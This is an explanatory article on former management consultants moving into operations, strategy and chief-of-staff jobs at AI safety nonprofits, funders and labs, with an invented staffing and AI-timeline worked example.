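# Former management consultants in operations, strategy and chief-of-staff roles at AI safety organizations

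## What do management consultants do, and which AI safety jobs do they take?

Management consultants advise organizations on strategy or operations, usually in small teams that spend weeks or months on a single project. The best-known firms are McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and Bain. Many of their recruits leave within a few years, and some now work at AI safety organizations, which are the nonprofits, funders and company teams that try to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. These former consultants mostly work outside research, in roles such as operations, programme management, strategy and chief of staff.

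People in the field call someone who does such work across several functions a generalist, and nearly everything published about these jobs covers generalists as a group. Some employers list consulting as one of several useful backgrounds, but that only shows whom they would consider, which is weaker evidence than a list of whom they hired.

### Firms and ranks

Strategy consultants advise senior managers on large decisions, such as which markets to enter, what to charge and whether to buy a competitor. Operations consultants help carry out decisions, such as by making a client's recruitment more efficient. *Management consulting*, a 2015 report by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, divides the industry roughly along this line. McKinsey, BCG and Bain do mainly strategy, while the "Big Four" (PwC, EY, Deloitte and KPMG) do mainly operations work, alongside auditing and accounting. Boutiques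 are small firms that specialize in one subject or type of problem.

In some regions, the three strategy firms may do much the same implementation work as the Big Four, according to Agarwalla, Lichy and Grabaak, who in 2022 drew on interviews with and feedback from more than 15 consultants. They still rated the Big Four as particularly good places to learn operations. Boutiques often care more about experience in their speciality than about academic credentials, and are less likely to hire new graduates.

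The three strategy firms have similar ranks under confusingly different names. An "associate" at BCG is near the start of a career, while an "associate" at McKinsey has typically been to business or graduate school. The firms' own recruiting pages, McKinsey's *Be in the room where it happens*, BCG's *Generalist Consulting* and Bain's *Management Consulting*, give these ladders:

| Stage | McKinsey | BCG | Bain | Main responsibility |
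|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Business analyst | Associate | Associate consultant | Research and analysis for part of a project |
| Post-MBA or equivalent | Associate | Consultant | Consultant | A larger share of the project |
| Project lead | Engagement manager | Project leader | Manager | The team and its daily work |
| Senior | Associate partner | Principal | Senior manager, then associate partner | Complex projects; first attempts to win business |
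| Partner | Partner | Partner | Partner | Client relationships and new business |

StrategyU, a company that teaches consulting skills, puts the first two stages together at four to five years, plus time at graduate school.

People begin to manage others at the second or third stage. Bain expects its consultants to direct the associate consultants on a project, while its managers pick the team and are responsible for the result. At McKinsey, people start managing others when they become engagement managers. McKinsey's *Engagement Manager*, an advert for posts in India, describes someone who leads and coaches three to five consultants and deals with the client day to day. Partners find new clients and keep existing ones.

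"Ex-McKinsey" on a CV can describe people with very different experience. Someone who left after two years as an analyst has done a lot of supervised analysis and has probably never managed anyone. An engagement manager has led small teams of people the firm had already recruited and trained, which is different from building a team from nothing. A partner has spent years winning executives' trust and selling work to them, which is closer to fundraising than to analysis.

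A consultant told 80,000 Hours for the 2015 report that about half make each promotion. Three promotions separate a post-MBA associate from a partner, so perhaps one in eight of those who aim for partnership reach it. A substantial share leave after two or three years, some to join a company's strategy team or become chief of staff to a chief executive or senior official. Consultants who take similar jobs at AI safety organizations are following an established career path.

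### From a client's question to a recommendation

Consultants call a project an engagement. It has one client, a defined question, a team, a fee and an end date. Suppose a supermarket chain wants to know whether to open shops in a neighbouring country. A partner agrees the scope and price with the chain's executives. The engagement manager then breaks the question down, often with an issue tree, a diagram that splits a question into smaller ones until each is small enough to analyse. Here the smaller questions might be how large the market is, who competes there and what the shops would cost. Each consultant takes one of these questions, and the analysts pull sales data, interview suppliers and build the spreadsheet.

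Fairly early, the team settles on a hypothesis, for example that the chain should enter the market by buying a local rival, and then looks for figures that would show it is wrong. The manager takes interim findings to the client's staff, who correct them and sometimes object. At the end, the team presents a recommendation to the client's management and sometimes stays to help carry it out.

McKinsey describes much the same sequence of steps for a new recruit in New York (*Business Analyst*) and a team leader with public-sector clients in London (*Engagement Manager*). Project lengths vary widely. The posts in India involve strategy projects of around three months and operational overhauls of up to 18 months, whereas 80,000 Hours wrote in 2015 of projects that took a month or two.

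It is less clear how much junior consultants learn about leadership by watching their clients' leaders. 80,000 Hours quoted an industry guide that describes teams reporting directly to chief executives, but the consultant it interviewed called this unusual and said that senior consultants handle senior clients.

People leave these years with career capital, meaning skills, connections, credentials, savings and knowledge that improve their later options. Agarwalla and colleagues list managing projects with many stakeholders, communicating with everyone from shop-floor staff to board members, learning new subjects quickly and solving problems in a structured way. They don't list living with the consequences of a recommendation. According to 80,000 Hours, consultants complain about missing that experience, as well as about the long hours and the slides.

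### The organizations that hire, and what they mean by "context"

Most AI safety employers are small. Research nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety study the risks of AI and argue for measures against them. Evaluators such as METR test whether AI models have capabilities that could lead to catastrophe. Field-building organizations bring new people into AI safety; one of them, Kairos, supports hundreds of entrants a year. Funders, above all Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), pay for much of this work. Frontier labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which build the most capable models, are far larger, and their safety teams are part of commercial businesses.

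Operations staff in AI safety distinguish hard ops from soft ops. Hard ops are specialist functions such as finance, law and human resources, which a good accountant or lawyer can do without knowing much about AI. Soft ops are programme, talent and general management work that depends on knowing the field. A former consultant who isn't qualified in law or accounting is mostly a candidate for soft ops.

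Soft ops require what hiring managers call "context", a working grasp of AI safety's arguments, organizations, people and priorities. 80,000 Hours' 2026 career review *Scaling organisations making AI go well* says that people need it to decide which donors to approach, how much public-relations risk to accept and how to draw up a budget when the organization expects AI to advance very fast. A newcomer with sound general judgement could get these decisions wrong because they rest on such unusual premises. For example, some teams think that humanity could go extinct within ten years, and they spend money accordingly. Busy teams are reluctant to take the time to teach all this. Well-defined jobs, such as building an IT system, usually require less context.

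Employers also want mission alignment, meaning commitment to the organization's purpose. (The term is unrelated to the alignment of AI systems.) A consultant may care a great deal about AI risk and still know none of the people or arguments in the field.

### What the jobs involve

A chief operating officer (COO) makes strategic decisions with the other leaders and then builds the systems to carry them out, including pay, hiring and management structure. One expert told 80,000 Hours that the work often resembles what strategy consultants do in other industries, except that the COO stays to lead the implementation.

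Ongoing management fills most of an operations leader's week. *Day in the Life* (Weldon, 2024) describes a Tuesday as director of internal operations at Open Philanthropy, a job close to a COO's. Weldon had a weekly check-in with the immigration manager about a new hire's visa, talked with staff two levels down, and held a session to find weak points in plans for a week when the office would hold five times its usual number of people. She then had a coaching call with another leader before turning to performance reviews and a supplier's proposal. Little of this resembles a strategy project. Weldon had a background in human resources and ten years' experience managing teams of 100 to 150 people, and later became COO of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

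A chief of staff helps one leader, known in the field as the principal, get more done. In the Center for AI Safety's 2026 advert *Chief of Staff*, the principal is the organization's President. The chief of staff runs a weekly executive meeting and a weekly meeting of team leads, controls the President's calendar, settles disagreements between executives and sometimes makes decisions on the President's behalf. One aim is for the organization to be able to run without the President for two weeks or more. The advert calls for 5 to 12 years of experience in chief-of-staff, programme management or comparable operational roles and does not mention consulting.

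Coefficient Giving's *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*, from late 2025, lists consulting among several kinds of useful experience for three chief-of-staff posts. On a typical day, the chief of staff sits in on one to three hours of the principal's meetings, works out next steps and spends the remaining time on projects. One sample project is a memo on how far the division's work is a bet that transformative AI will arrive soon. Another is a "listening tour" to collect criticism of the division's strategy from leaders in the field. Consultants would find this work familiar because it involves answering a bounded question, interviewing people and making a recommendation to senior people.

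Former consultants are less familiar with a chief of staff's relationship with the chief executive. In *“Chief of Staff” models from a long-time Chief of Staff*, a deputy to three leaders of the Centre for Effective Altruism distinguishes splitting a chief executive's job from sharing it. If the two split the job, the chief executive might raise money while the chief of staff sets budgets. If they share it, the chief executive talks to funders using material the chief of staff prepared. Sharing is especially valuable in the early months because the chief of staff learns how the chief executive thinks. Both arrangements fail if colleagues expect the chief executive to overturn the chief of staff's decisions.

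An applicant can't learn much about a chief-of-staff job from its title alone. At AI Alignment Foundation, a small alignment nonprofit, the *Chief of Staff* looks after the contacts database, the grant pipeline and the events calendar.

Programme managers design and run fellowships, workshops, events and publications. They propose a strategy and a measure of success, work with experts on the content, and then deliver the programme. Their weekly work depends on whether they are planning a programme or running one. Research managers do similar work for research projects, setting goals, helping with logistics and reviewing papers. Labs have similar roles, such as Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards*, who coordinates research, product and safety teams when the company releases a model.

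Strategy jobs at labs are the closest to consulting. Anthropic's *Strategy & Operations, Office of CCO* posting, from late 2025, involves taking over urgent pieces of work for a week or two at a time, drafting slides and preparing leadership meetings. Anthropic called a consulting background "ideal preparation" and wanted at least five years in consulting, strategy or something similar. The CCO is the chief commercial officer, and the job supports sales and product, so it is not a safety job, although Anthropic has a safety mission. A strategy and operations post for Anthropic's policy teams involves similar work, including briefing memos, offsites and headcount planning, and calls for seven years or more in chief-of-staff, operations, strategy or programme roles.

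### How size changes the work

All of these jobs change as an organization grows, and the COO's changes the most. In a team of about ten, the head of operations does most things personally. Kairos advertised for a head of operations as its third employee. 80,000 Hours found that even COOs may run hiring rounds or events themselves at this stage, though they almost always hand payroll and taxes to someone else.

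In 2024, when METR had about 20 people, its *Head of Operations* was to be responsible for all core operational functions. A year later, its *Director of Operations* was to advise the chief executive and manage about five staff across legal work, finance, IT, recruiting and other functions. An organization of 40 probably needs something similar. An engagement manager also leads about five people, but the director's staff are specialists who will still be there the next year.

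As an organization approaches 100 staff, the head of operations manages other managers, as Weldon did, and operations needs an internal structure. 80,000 Hours has 15 operations staff in four sub-teams and planned to pass 20 in 2026. In its *Expression of Interest*, it sought a chief of staff who would work only for the operations director, run quarterly planning and take on projects that fit no sub-team. It named consulting as one relevant background. In a 2026 collection of staff accounts from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker who joined in December 2025 recalled that more than a third of the staff worked in operations at the time.

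### Why demand rose in 2025 and 2026

Money and headcount have grown faster than the supply of people who can manage them. Coefficient Giving expected its catastrophic-risk division, which also covers biosecurity, to make over $500 million in grants in 2025. Its technical AI safety team had tripled in a year but still had only six people to handle about $150 million of annual grants, or about $25 million each. 80,000 Hours reported in 2026 that some philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars in the coming years, and that at least one nonprofit planned to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year. Kairos was also recruiting to double in size, according to its *Generalist (Talent Ops)* job listing.

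Qualified people are in short supply. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the number of people making AI safety grants at a few dozen worldwide and describes senior operators with deep context as scarce. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) lists chiefs of staff among the hardest people to find. Part of the problem is that employers want proof of good judgement about AI safety, but outsiders have few chances to show it.

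These accounts come from employers and an adviser that helps them recruit, both of whom have some reason to stress the shortage. The staff numbers and grant totals are harder to discount. A shortage of managers does not necessarily mean more jobs for consultants, though. Many organizations have responded by training and promoting their own junior staff, and one expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept a candidate with several fewer years of management experience if that person could stand in for the organization's leaders on questions of strategy.

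## Who has made the move, and how common is it?

A few former management consultants have reached senior non-research jobs at AI safety organizations, but nobody seems to have counted them. The evidence is mostly two- or three-sentence staff biographies from employers' websites, and figures from one nonprofit that helps consultants change careers. Frontier labs rarely publish such biographies, so most of the people below work at nonprofits or at one funder.

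### Former consultants in AI safety jobs

Rajiv Dattani reached the most senior position in consulting. He was a partner in McKinsey's London office, where he advised insurers, asset managers and private-equity firms on strategy, mergers and performance, according to McKinsey's *Rajiv Dattani*. He later became COO of METR. According to METR's *Rajiv Dattani*, he oversaw its operations and led its relationships with labs, funders and other evaluators, including the American and British governments' AI institutes.

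The first part is much like being a partner. METR needs the labs' cooperation to test their models before release, so someone has to win and keep executives' trust. The operations work is probably less familiar to a partner, because a firm as large as McKinsey has departments for finance and recruitment.

Dattani has since left METR and co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which came out of stealth in July 2025 with $15 million of seed funding (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). AIUC writes standards for AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and audits businesses against those standards. It also offers insurance on better terms to businesses with safer systems, according to Reinsurance News. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview for The Cognitive Revolution, Dattani said the company does all three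 because insurers can't tell a good risk from a bad one without a standard, and a standard means little if companies certify themselves. He compared the plan to car insurers' crash tests and to the fire insurers of Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia, whose work led to building codes.

Dattani seems to have brought AIUC knowledge of the insurance industry from McKinsey at least as much as general problem-solving skill. A partner who had advised only companies in other industries would not have had that knowledge.

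Chris Akin, the COO of Apollo Research, did some consulting during a longer business career. Apollo studies whether AI systems will scheme against and deceive their users. In Foresight Institute's *Chris Akin*, he says he runs legal, finance, hiring, commercial work and corporate governance, and previously spent fifteen years building operations and commercial teams. That work ranged from launching consumer brands in East Africa to advising companies of all sizes. The Org's directory entry, *Christopher Akin*, lists jobs as a strategy consultant at CLA Consulting and vice president of global sales at BURN Manufacturing, as well as two companies he founded. Founding companies probably prepared him better for contracts, hiring and cash flow than advising them did, though he doesn't say so.

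Three people moved from the big strategy firms to Coefficient Giving:

- George Rosenfeld was a consultant at McKinsey and then chief of staff at Effective Ventures UK, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible.) He joined the funder in March 2024 and is now deputy director for global catastrophic risks, overseeing the technical AI safety team among others, according to Coefficient Giving's *George Rosenfeld*.
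- Lucas Le Merlus Schmuck was an associate consultant at Bain, the firm's entry-level rank. He became chief of staff for technical AI safety in March 2025, when the funder was still called Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Lucas Le Merlus Schmuck* adds that he was also studying for a master's degree in public policy.
- Ed Williams was a consultant at BCG and also worked on AI data-centre policy in the British civil service. He joined in May 2026 as an associate programme officer for AI governance, according to Coefficient Giving's *Ed Williams*. That is a grant-making job rather than an operations one.

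Rosenfeld and Williams each had another relevant job besides consulting, so their biographies can't show whether consulting or the other job got them hired. Le Merlus Schmuck is the clearest case of a junior consultant getting one of these jobs without years of management experience elsewhere.

None of these biographies gives the number of years spent at the firm or describes what the person learned from consulting. Rosenfeld's and Williams's ranks are also uncertain, because "consultant" is a formal grade at some firms as well as the everyday word for anyone who works in consulting.

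The number of ex-consultants also depends on what counts as consulting. Georg Arndt, chief of staff at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit, used to be an economic consultant at NERA, according to GovAI's page *Georg Arndt*. Economic consultants, however, mostly produce analysis for regulators and lawsuits. Arndt had also managed projects at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and run a related foundation. Anastacia Button-Gentry, a people-operations specialist at GovAI, has experience in corporate restructuring consultancy, local government and the Home Office, according to GovAI's page *Anastacia Button-Gentry*.

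Conor McGurk, now a chief of staff in biosecurity at Coefficient Giving, did some consulting between jobs in software and product development, then co-founded the nonprofit Safe AI Forum. Coefficient Giving's *Conor McGurk* doesn't specify what kind of consulting it was. Ben Esche, interim lead of the funder's capacity-building programme, worked at Deloitte, but as a forensic accountant (Coefficient Giving's *Ben Esche*). Of everyone named so far, four are former consultants on a strict count, all from McKinsey, BCG or Bain, and nine are on a loose count.

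### People who reached similar jobs another way

Consulting experience is not a requirement at METR. Emma Abele had a background in fluid mechanics and in teaching about large societal problems when she joined as chief of staff in March 2023. She gradually took on more of the work of building and managing the team, made key decisions with METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and became executive director, according to METR's *Emma Abele*. She seems to have been promoted because she did well as chief of staff while the organization was growing.

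Parv Mahajan, chief of staff to METR's president, came from technical work. He tested frontier models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks at the Georgia Tech Research Institute, and he still does research, including safety evaluations of Chinese models, according to METR's *Parv Mahajan*. Very few consultants could help a principal with technical research of that kind.

The Center for AI Safety has chosen people who had already run operations at larger or more commercial organizations. It announced that its COO, Josué Estrada, had been COO of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a large philanthropy, and before that of Salesforce.org. In June 2026 it appointed Phil Lau, a former Google executive, as vice president of operations. He had most recently been COO of a digital design agency, where he was responsible for profit and loss (Center for AI Safety, 2026). Consultants often advise people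 in such jobs but seldom hold them while working at a consulting firm.

Coefficient Giving offers the closest comparison because several people there have had the same job title. Besides Le Merlus Schmuck and McGurk, at least three others have been chiefs of staff:

- Ryan Fugate, in AI governance and policy, had been GovAI's director of operations, according to Open Philanthropy's *Ryan Fugate*.
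- Darius Meissner, on the executive team for catastrophic risks, had run an AI policy careers programme at the Horizon Institute for Public Service (Coefficient Giving's *Darius Meissner*).
- Ben Bateman, in technical AI safety, had been director of operations at a fund concerned with the risks of mirror biology, after six years at the charity evaluator GiveWell (Coefficient Giving's *Ben Bateman*).

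Bateman took the title in May 2026, fourteen months after Le Merlus Schmuck joined the same team with the same title. The funder has therefore hired both a junior consultant and a veteran of nonprofit operations for what looks like one job. Four of the five chiefs of staff came from nonprofits working on catastrophic risks or technology policy, and one came from a consulting firm. Five people are too few for a percentage, and there may have been other chiefs of staff, but the pattern fits what employers say about wanting people who already have context.

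### Consultants for Impact and the available counts

Consultants for Impact, a nonprofit that advises consultants on their careers, is the only organization that publishes figures on this kind of move. A group of BCG and McKinsey consultants started it in 2019 as the Effective Altruism Consulting Network, according to Impactpool's *CFI*. At first it mainly introduced other consultants to effective altruism. It hired its first full-time employee in 2022. By the time it changed its name in May 2024, it saw its job as helping organizations find staff and consultants find "high-impact" work.

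In the post announcing its new name, Consultants for Impact reported that since its founding it had advised more than 500 consultants one to one, made over 1,500 introductions, and helped employers find candidates for more than 70 hiring rounds. It also said it had "meaningfully supported" more than 30 people's moves into high-impact careers. It named four former consultants who had become senior figures in effective altruism, but didn't report how many of the 30-plus people went into AI safety.

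Later figures describe the size of the network, not the number of career changes. An undated Impactpool profile puts it at over 1,000 professionals. By mid-2026, Idealist's *Consultants for Impact* put the number of consultants the organization supported at more than 1,500, while an AI-written summary of a job advert on the effective altruism *Opportunities Board* put it at more than 2,500. These figures may count different things, such as members and newsletter subscribers. The Idealist profile also names six organizations that consultants have joined: Anthropic, the RAND Corporation, the World Bank, GiveWell and two animal charities. Probably only the moves to Anthropic and RAND could have involved AI safety, and even those may not have, because Anthropic employs many people in sales and product, and RAND studies many subjects besides AI.

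The group's funding is more closely connected to AI. Before 2022, the group had received a little over $150,000 from effective altruism funders (EA Forum's *Consultants for Impact*). Open Philanthropy then took over, giving $380,000 in May 2023 (Longterm Wiki's *Effective Altruism Consulting Network*). It later granted $1,397,395 over two years (Open Philanthropy's *Consultants for Impact General Support*), and another $318,000 paid for a trial fellowship for people changing careers (Open Philanthropy's *Consultants for Impact Career Transition Fellowship*). The three grants total about $2.1 million and all came from a programme that builds the workforce addressing global catastrophic risks, including AI. The funder evidently expects some consultants to end up working on those risks, but the grant pages don't include a count of how many have.

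Consultants for Impact had a team of five in mid-2026. When it advertised for its most senior operations job, it asked for someone who had built or greatly expanded operations at a nonprofit or startup, but it did not ask for consulting experience (Consultants for Impact's *Operations Director / VP of Operations* (2026)).

Business Insider also reported on the trend on July 30, 2026, in an article headlined "Consultants have found an unlikely new career path: policing AI". It quoted Namaan Mian, COO of Management Consulted, which prepares people for consulting interviews, as saying "Anecdotally, the field is gaining popularity." Management Consulted described growing interest in AI safety and governance in its notice of the article, *Consultants have found an unlikely new career path* (2026), and said that technology, startups, private equity and venture capital were still common exits. Mian's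 company hears from a lot of consultants, so his remark is some evidence of what they are considering. But he gave no number, and consultants can be interested in the field without being hired into it.

### Why success stories can't give a rate

Dividing the 30 supported moves by the 500 people advised gives 6%, which is not a reliable success rate for consultants. The 500 included people who had not yet entered consulting, and presumably some who never applied for another job. Others may have moved after May 2024, or without enough help from the nonprofit to count. Consultants for Impact also gives priority to people who are strongly committed and close to a career decision, who are probably more likely to move than the average consultant. Some of these problems raise the figure and others lower it. The 30 moves cover every cause, so the figure for AI safety alone must be lower unless all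 30 were into AI safety.

Staff biographies show who was hired but not how many people applied, so they can't give a success rate. If ten former consultants had operations jobs at AI safety nonprofits, the staff pages would look the same whether 20 consultants had applied (a 50% success rate) or 1,000 (1%). A consultant choosing between careers would also need the rate for other applicants. A 5% success rate for consultants would be encouraging if startup managers succeeded 2% of the time, but discouraging if they succeeded 15% of the time.

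There is very little record of consultants who tried to make the move and failed. 80,000 Hours reports that experienced professionals who seem to fit a job are sometimes rejected early, with only a vague explanation. Most of them presumably stay in their industry, and no AI safety organization lists them on its website.

Jim Chapman's account of trying to change careers shows some of the effort that a biography leaves out. He was a 57-year-old urban planning consultant, not a management consultant, when he decided in 2023 to work on existential risks. In *From Comfort Zone to Frontiers of Impact*, he recounts that by the end of 2024 he had spent about 740 hours on the attempt, met about 140 people and applied for 21 jobs. Another mid-career job seeker, coached by Consultants for Impact, describes in *To the Bat Mobile* having more than 100 one-to-one conversations and spending roughly 40%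 of the time on applications and work tests, the sample tasks that employers set during hiring.

Career programmes could publish better figures, but few do. An audit of 17 AI safety talent programmes, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that none had published a comparison group, so there is no way to tell how many of their participants would have found jobs anyway. In 2026, 474 organizations and projects applied to Coefficient Giving for grants to help people into high-impact careers. Coefficient Giving found that applicants tracked their results in widely different ways, so one programme's count of career transitions may not be comparable with another's. It is considering whether to help set common standards.

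AI safety employers could get closer to an answer by using their own applicant records to compare the hiring rate for former consultants with the rate for other applicants who had similar experience and knowledge of AI safety. None appears to have published such a comparison.

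## Does consulting's way of structuring problems suit AI safety decisions?

Structured problem solving is one of the main skills consultants expect to take with them when they leave, and firms select for it when hiring. Candidates spend much of a consulting interview breaking a company's problem into smaller ones. The consultants Agarwalla and colleagues asked had practised 10 to 20 such cases before their interviews.

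The method suits a bounded decision, such as whether a nonprofit can manage twice as many staff. It helps much less with deciding which decision deserves attention, which is often the harder task at an AI safety organization. Nobody appears to have tested whether former consultants make better strategic decisions there than other people do. The evidence is mostly the method's own teaching materials and employers' statements about what they want. Trying the method on a realistic case also shows where it stops helping.

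### The seven steps

Charles Conn, a former McKinsey partner, drafted the firm's original internal presentation on problem solving. In McKinsey's *How to master the seven-step problem-solving process*, he and Hugo Sarrazin, a senior partner, describe seven steps: define the problem, split it up, choose which parts to work on, plan the work, analyse, pull the findings together and persuade someone to act.

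Sarrazin thinks defining the problem matters most. "Can we grow in Japan?" is too loose because it doesn't specify a product, a customer segment or a sales channel. When the people involved argue over the wording, they often find they had completely different ideas of why they were meeting. Conn also wants to know how soon the decision-maker needs an answer, how precise it has to be and which options are off limits.

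The team then draws an issue tree. Conn's usual tree for a business starts with profit, which splits into revenue and cost. Revenue splits into price and quantity, and cost into fixed and variable cost. This tree is MECE, or "mutually exclusive, collectively exhaustive", which means the branches don't overlap and leave nothing out. If branches overlap, the team counts something twice, and if they leave a gap, the team may miss the real cause.

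Barbara Minto coined the abbreviation MECE at McKinsey, where she worked from 1963 to 1973 and edited other consultants' reports. According to McKinsey's *Barbara Minto*, she noticed that she kept rearranging their ideas into pyramids. Each point had to summarize the points below it, and the points in a group had to be of the same kind and in a logical order. Consultants now use the pyramid mainly to put the answer first in their writing, but Minto describes it as a way of finding out what you think.

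Profit is an easy case because arithmetic guarantees that the branches add up. Most questions allow several MECE trees, and some are much more useful than others. Conn and McLean's *Bulletproof Problem Solving* (2018) describes a team studying asthma in Sydney. The disease was only 10% more common in the west of the city than in the north, but deaths and hospital stays were 54–65% higher. If the team had looked only at how many people had asthma, it would have missed most of the difference. Conn likes to try two or three splits for this reason.

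Teams next form a hypothesis. Conn asks them for a "one-day answer", or even a one-hour answer, and expects them to revise it. He distrusts any 50-page work plan that covers three months, because the team will learn things that make it obsolete. *McKinsey problem solving process*, by Slideworks, a company that sells slide templates, recommends starting from a hypothesis for market entry, mergers and operational improvements, where the problem is complex and the data may be incomplete.

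A team can't analyse every branch, so it ranks them by how much each affects the outcome and how much anyone can change it. When Conn worked on saving Pacific salmon, ocean conditions turned out to matter a great deal, but nobody could alter them, so the team concentrated on fish habitats and fishing practices. Analysis starts with simple statistics and gets more elaborate only if the stakes justify it. Finally, the team has to turn its findings into an answer to "What should I do?", a step that Conn says young problem solvers often skip.

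### Should a nonprofit grow from 40 staff to 80?

Here is an invented example. An AI safety nonprofit has 40 staff and is deciding whether to have 80 a year from now. (80,000 Hours knows of a real nonprofit with the same plan, but none of the figures below come from it.) A usable version of the question might be: "Should we commit this month to employing 80 people in a year's time, or grow more slowly?" A consultant might split it like this:

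| Branch | Question | First guess |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Is there useful work for 40 more people? | Yes; two programmes turn away good applicants |
| Funding | Can the nonprofit pay them for two years, at $200,000 each a year? | Probably; one funder is interested in giving the $16 million |
| Hiring | Can it recruit 34 good people who won't manage anyone? | Probably, at nearly three a month |
| Management capacity | Can it find six more managers? | Unclear |
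| Risk | What could growth damage even if everything else goes well? | Decisions get slower, and a change of plan could mean layoffs |

New managers could count under both hiring and management capacity, so they all go under management capacity to keep the branches from overlapping. The one-day answer is yes, because there is plenty of work and a funder might pay for it.

The figure of six managers is based on seven direct reports per manager. At present, 39 people need a manager (everyone except the chief executive). Dividing 39 by seven gives 5.6, so the nonprofit needs six managers, including the chief executive. With 80 staff, 79 people need a manager, which takes twelve managers. The structure also has to change, because the chief executive can supervise five other managers directly but not eleven. At least four of the eleven must report to another manager.

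Extra money doesn't quickly remove this limit. If the nonprofit finds only three new managers, it will have nine, who can supervise 63 people. The largest sensible staff is then 64, however much the funder offers. The nonprofit may therefore be able to answer the question from its management capacity alone, before anyone negotiates a grant.

Seven is a reasonable assumption, though perhaps a generous one. McKinsey's *How to identify the right ‘spans of control’ for your organization* rejects the idea of one correct number. It suggests six or seven reports where staff can work independently after about a year, but three to five where the work varies a lot and takes several years to learn. Bain's *Streamlining spans and layers* reports an average of six to seven in a database of more than 125 global companies. In the United States, the median is about six, according to Gallup's Jim Harter,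 in *Span of Control*, although a minority of very large teams pulled the average up to 12.1 in 2025. None of these figures is specific to AI safety organizations, so it is worth checking how much the answer depends on the assumption:

| Reports per manager | Managers for 40 staff | Managers for 80 staff | New managers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 7 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 10 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

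In a research organization, the right number of direct reports per manager is probably closer to four than to ten, especially if the organization promotes researchers who want to keep doing research. Harter found that managers spend a median of 40% of their time on their own work. Those who spend more than that are less engaged in their jobs, and the problem gets worse as their teams grow.

The nonprofit can also assign a probability to each branch. Suppose it has a 90% chance of getting the money, an 80% chance of recruiting the 34 other staff and a 50% chance of finding the six managers. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%. Making the money certain would raise this only to 40%. A 75% chance of finding the managers would raise it to 54%, so the director should spend next week looking for them.

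MECE branches are not necessarily statistically independent, though it is easy to assume they are. Good managers attract good staff, so finding the managers might raise the chance of filling the other jobs from 80% to 90%. The overall chance would then be about 40% instead of 36%.

An issue tree also leaves out the order of events. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Lawfare in 2026 that many ambitious plans for handling AI fail when someone plays them through step by step. In the growth plan, for example, if it takes six months to hire the new managers and settle them in, the other 34 people must arrive in the second half of the year, at nearly six a month instead of three.

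A sensible recommendation would be to look for three managers now, plan for about 60 staff, and decide in six months whether to plan for 80. Most of the reasoning so far is ordinary consulting work, and a former consultant would probably do it well.

### A three-year horizon and a fifteen-year horizon

The tree so far gives every year equal weight, but many AI safety organizations think their work matters most before very powerful AI arrives. Suppose the nonprofit counts only work done before then. It is choosing between a fast plan, which reaches 80 staff in a year, and a gradual plan, which takes about four years and trains its own junior staff as managers. The invented figures below measure each year's output by the number of fully effective staff needed to produce it.

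| | Fast plan | Gradual plan |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 35 | 42 |
| Year 2 | 60 | 50 |
| Year 3 | 68 | 60 |
| Year 4 | 68 | 70 |
| Each year from 5 to 15 | 68 | 80 |
| Total over 3 years | 163 | 152 |
| Total over 15 years | 979 | 1,102 |

Under the fast plan, output falls below 40 in the first year because existing staff spend so much time interviewing and training. Later, 80 people do the work of 68 because the nonprofit hired or promoted some of its managers in a hurry.

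The fast plan is ahead by 11 person-years if powerful AI is three years away, but behind by 123 if it is fifteen years away. The advice on nearly every branch changes too. With three years left, the nonprofit should choose projects that will finish soon, spend its reserves and look for experienced managers from outside. With fifteen, it can train its own people, save some money and turn down mediocre candidates.

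A short horizon doesn't always favour hurrying, though. If only one year were left, the fast plan would produce less than hiring nobody.

The nonprofit doesn't know which horizon is right, so it has to estimate how likely each one is. Let p be the probability of the three-year horizon and 1 − p the probability of the fifteen-year one. The fast plan is better on average if 11p is greater than 123(1 − p), which means p is above about 92%.

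Forecasters disagree widely about p. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean roughly the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than stop using AI. By contrast, the superforecasters (people with excellent prediction records) in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave a median year of 2047 for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

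Some of the gap comes from the definitions. Lee (2026) explains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the institute's panel had to imagine AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. That is a broader milestone than replacing AI researchers. The panel also answered in April and May 2026, before much of the evidence that Lifland's group used was available.

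Recent forecasting records favour the shorter estimates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most, but AI experts had underestimated it too. These errors are a reason to give the panel's date of 2047 less weight, though errors over 18 months don't prove it wrong.

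Forecasters who expected faster progress have been surprised too. In November 2026, METR's estimates implied that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest model forecast from Lifland and colleagues had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

Kokotajlo's own estimates have moved in both directions. His median estimate was 2027 in January 2025 and the end of 2029 by that August, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved his median for a narrower milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An organization that bases a budget on such a forecast should record the forecast's date and decide when to review it.

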